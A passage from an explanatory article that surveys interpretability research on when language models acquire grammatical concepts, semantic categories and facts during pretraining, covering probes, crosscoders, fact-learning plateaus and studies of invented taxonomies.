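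Concept Energy can't distinguish between these, and Wang and colleagues say it isn't evidence that a model uses a concept. They also warn that a probe's subspace can include things that merely correlate with the concept. A different method might find other directions for the same concept, as with BERT's two subspaces for gender, and Concept Energy might then peak at a different time.

### When the output changes

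To compare these dates with the model's behaviour, Wang and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-410M. They used a probe to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural from the activations just before it. The probe's predictions improved fastest around step 300 and Concept Energy peaked around step 360, which is about the same time. The model's accuracy at preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones rose fastest later, around step 1,400.

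The gap may be smaller than it looks. In the probe's sentences, at least one noun between the subject and the verb had the opposite number from the subject, as in "The teachers near the desk are". A rule that used only the last word before the verb was therefore right 85% of the time. The probe reached 93% after about 1,000 steps, so some of its earlier improvement may have come from using that word rather than from tracking the subject.

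A concept can also stay readable after it has lost much of its influence on the output. Early in training, a model's predictions come close to just favouring common tokens. They were closest to this at step 256 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger one, then moved away from it as the models used context more. After that, a probe could still read token frequency from the activations.

### Matching features across checkpoints

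Wang and colleagues had to choose their 12 concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder avoids this, but researchers who train one for each checkpoint must then match features across checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains that this matching is error-prone because autoencoders that start from different random weights learn partly different features.

A crosscoder is an autoencoder with one list of features for all the checkpoints:

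f = σ(Σₜ W_enc,t xₜ + b_enc)

x̂ₜ = W_dec,t f + b_dec,t

Here xₜ is the vector of activations at checkpoint t for a given token. All checkpoints share the list f, but each has its own weights for rebuilding its activations from f. If a feature doesn't exist yet at a checkpoint, training shrinks its weights there almost to zero, so the size of these weights shows how strongly the feature is present.

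Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. In the first phase of training, the models mostly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Most of the lasting features began to form around step 1,000. Features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help the model copy earlier sequences mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Another language model rated the complexity of a sample of 100 features, and the more complex ones tended to peak later, though the correlation was only 0.31.

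Some features were present before any training, so finding a feature doesn't always show that the model has learned something. Around step 1,000, most features also turned nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. If a concept were a fixed direction, the model would have lost most of its early concepts and gained new ones. The crosscoder counts the old and new directions as the same feature because they respond to the same tokens.

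*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) examines which features a model uses to choose the right verb. For each feature, the researchers estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if they set the feature to zero. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect. The table gives examples from Pythia-1B after training on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000).

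| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The important features shifted from single words and pieces of words to whole grammatical classes. This shift continued after accuracy had levelled off at about 4 billion training tokens, so the model's answers stayed much the same while the features behind them changed. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features specific to one language were also replaced by features shared across languages. One shared feature responded to words for a boss in five languages, including "chief" and the Spanish "jefe".

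Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by hand, which they acknowledge is partly subjective. They also acknowledge that their estimates of each feature's effect don't guarantee that the feature was a cause. The general shift is still plausible, since they found it in different families of models. It suggests that a model can pick the right verb for many plural nouns before it has a general concept of a plural noun, much as the arithmetic network got individual sums right before it relied on circles.

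Features for the meanings of words have received less attention. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for semantic categories. They found that features for these categories emerge at clear thresholds in both training time and model size.

### How a model learns facts about individuals

It is hard to date a fact in an ordinary language model, because nobody controls how often the training text states it. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, therefore trained small language models, with about 44 million weights, on biographies of invented people. Each person had a birthdate, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of residence. The researchers tested the models on sentences whose wording they had not seen for that person, so remembering a sentence was not enough. They found three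 phases:

1. The model quickly learned how common each answer was overall. After "is a native of", for example, it predicted cities in about the right proportions, whoever the sentence was about.
2. Its performance then stopped improving. It did as well as anything could without knowing about individuals, and the length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people.
3. It gradually learned which answers belonged to which person.

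During the plateau, the model developed the attention it later needed to recall facts. To predict where someone was born, it had to use the person's name, but at first it relied mainly on the words that showed what kind of answer to give, so errors in the answer did little to change how it processed the name. Its attention to the name grew throughout the plateau.

Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by training new models that had to use attention patterns copied from a checkpoint of an earlier model. The new models had no plateau when the patterns came from after the earlier model's plateau. They learned more slowly with patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 than with patterns from an untrained model, presumably because the early patterns directed attention away from the name. The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others.

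The model seems to have acquired the concept of a birthplace before it learned where anyone was born. But in the same phase it also learned a generalisation about what proportion of people come from each city, and the experiment does not separate this from the concept. The model may also have had only a list of likely words and no concept of a birthplace.

The model's general expectations also caused mistakes. As soon as it learned facts about individuals, it began making overconfident predictions about people absent from its training data. Further training on new people quickly damaged its recall of facts about the earlier ones.

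Some concepts may have to wait for the facts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained very small transformers on pairs of statements, each linking a subject to an attribute. In a fraction ρ of the pairs both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A network that can tell whether the first statement is true predicts the second better, and when there are many possible attributes, the improvement is about

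H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per pair. This is 1 bit if half the pairs are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are. Real text provides a similar incentive, since Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events mentioned in the same news article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict.

The networks memorised the correct attributes before their activations began to separate true statements from false ones. The mechanism that separates them compares the attribute in the text with the one the network has stored, so it can't work until the network has stored some. "True" here means only what the training data usually states, but this distinction is still an example of something like a concept that a network could not have acquired without first learning facts.

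### Why the dates are hard to compare

These studies might suggest that language models learn grammar first, then categories and finally facts. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* They tested checkpoints of models from four families on 91 tasks, including grammatical and factual ones, and recorded when accuracy first passed a fixed threshold. The models learned to copy early, then to change word forms, such as "run" to "running", and then to do tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, but much less consistent when the threshold depended on each model's own best score.

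Tasks that combined two skills, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", usually passed the threshold no earlier than their parts did. But in 22 of 76 cases, the combined task passed before at least one of its parts. So a model that fails a test of some skill may still be able to use that skill in a harder task, and passing the test late doesn't prove that the model learned the skill late.

Frequency is a more serious problem. Almost every page contains plural nouns, but a particular person's birthplace may appear once in a million pages. If grammar comes first, that may be because models learn common patterns before rare ones, not concepts before facts. The plateau in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, since it lasted longer when each person appeared less often.

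The studies also differ in subject matter, since Wang and colleagues, like Bayazit and colleagues, tracked mostly lexical or grammatical concepts, and Zucchet and colleagues tracked facts about invented people. Even if a model acquires the concept of a preposition before it learns that someone comes from Shanghai, it may not be able to acquire the concept of a whale before it has any beliefs about whales. To find out whether it can, researchers have to track a concept together with the generalisations that use it.

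### One category and its generalisations

*Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. The researchers invented eight things with names such as "bisder" and "ruper", arranged in pairs within larger groups. Things in the same group shared properties, which also had made-up names. The researchers continued the ordinary training of partly trained Pythia and OLMo 2 models, but for 5,000 steps they mixed in sentences that stated these properties and never the groups.

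The models also read that a bisder "chubbles bragely", but never that a ruper does, although the two belonged to the same pair. To see whether a model extended the property to rupers, Sobotka and colleagues measured

advantage = log P(bisder's property | ruper) − average log P(other things' properties | ruper)

where the other properties belonged to things outside the pair. The advantage was positive, so the models generalised within the category more than across categories. It disappeared when the training text contained no shared properties. After the training, a clustering method recovered the whole arrangement of groups from the activations of the OLMo model with 1 billion weights, and almost all of it from those of Pythia-160M. It could not do so beforehand.

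Larger models memorised the stated facts faster but generalised less from the same amount of text. A model can therefore learn facts about the members of a category without generalising across it to the same degree. When the researchers regrouped the same names, the models gradually lost the old generalisations and learned the new ones less well than models that had never seen the old groups. Evidently, a model's existing beliefs about some things can make it harder for the model to learn a new way of classifying them.

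Sobotka and colleagues tracked the models' predictions throughout this training, for both the stated facts and the generalisations, but they ran the clustering only before and after it. We therefore can't tell whether the categories formed first, the generalisations formed first, or both developed together as in Saxe and colleagues' equations. Running the clustering at every checkpoint would help, but these categories consist only of shared properties, so a model can't pick out a category without learning which properties go together. By contrast, a model could learn to recognise talk of whales from stories about ships and harpoons that never mention how whales breathe. No study seems to have tracked a concept like that of a whale through a language model's training together with the generalisations that use it.
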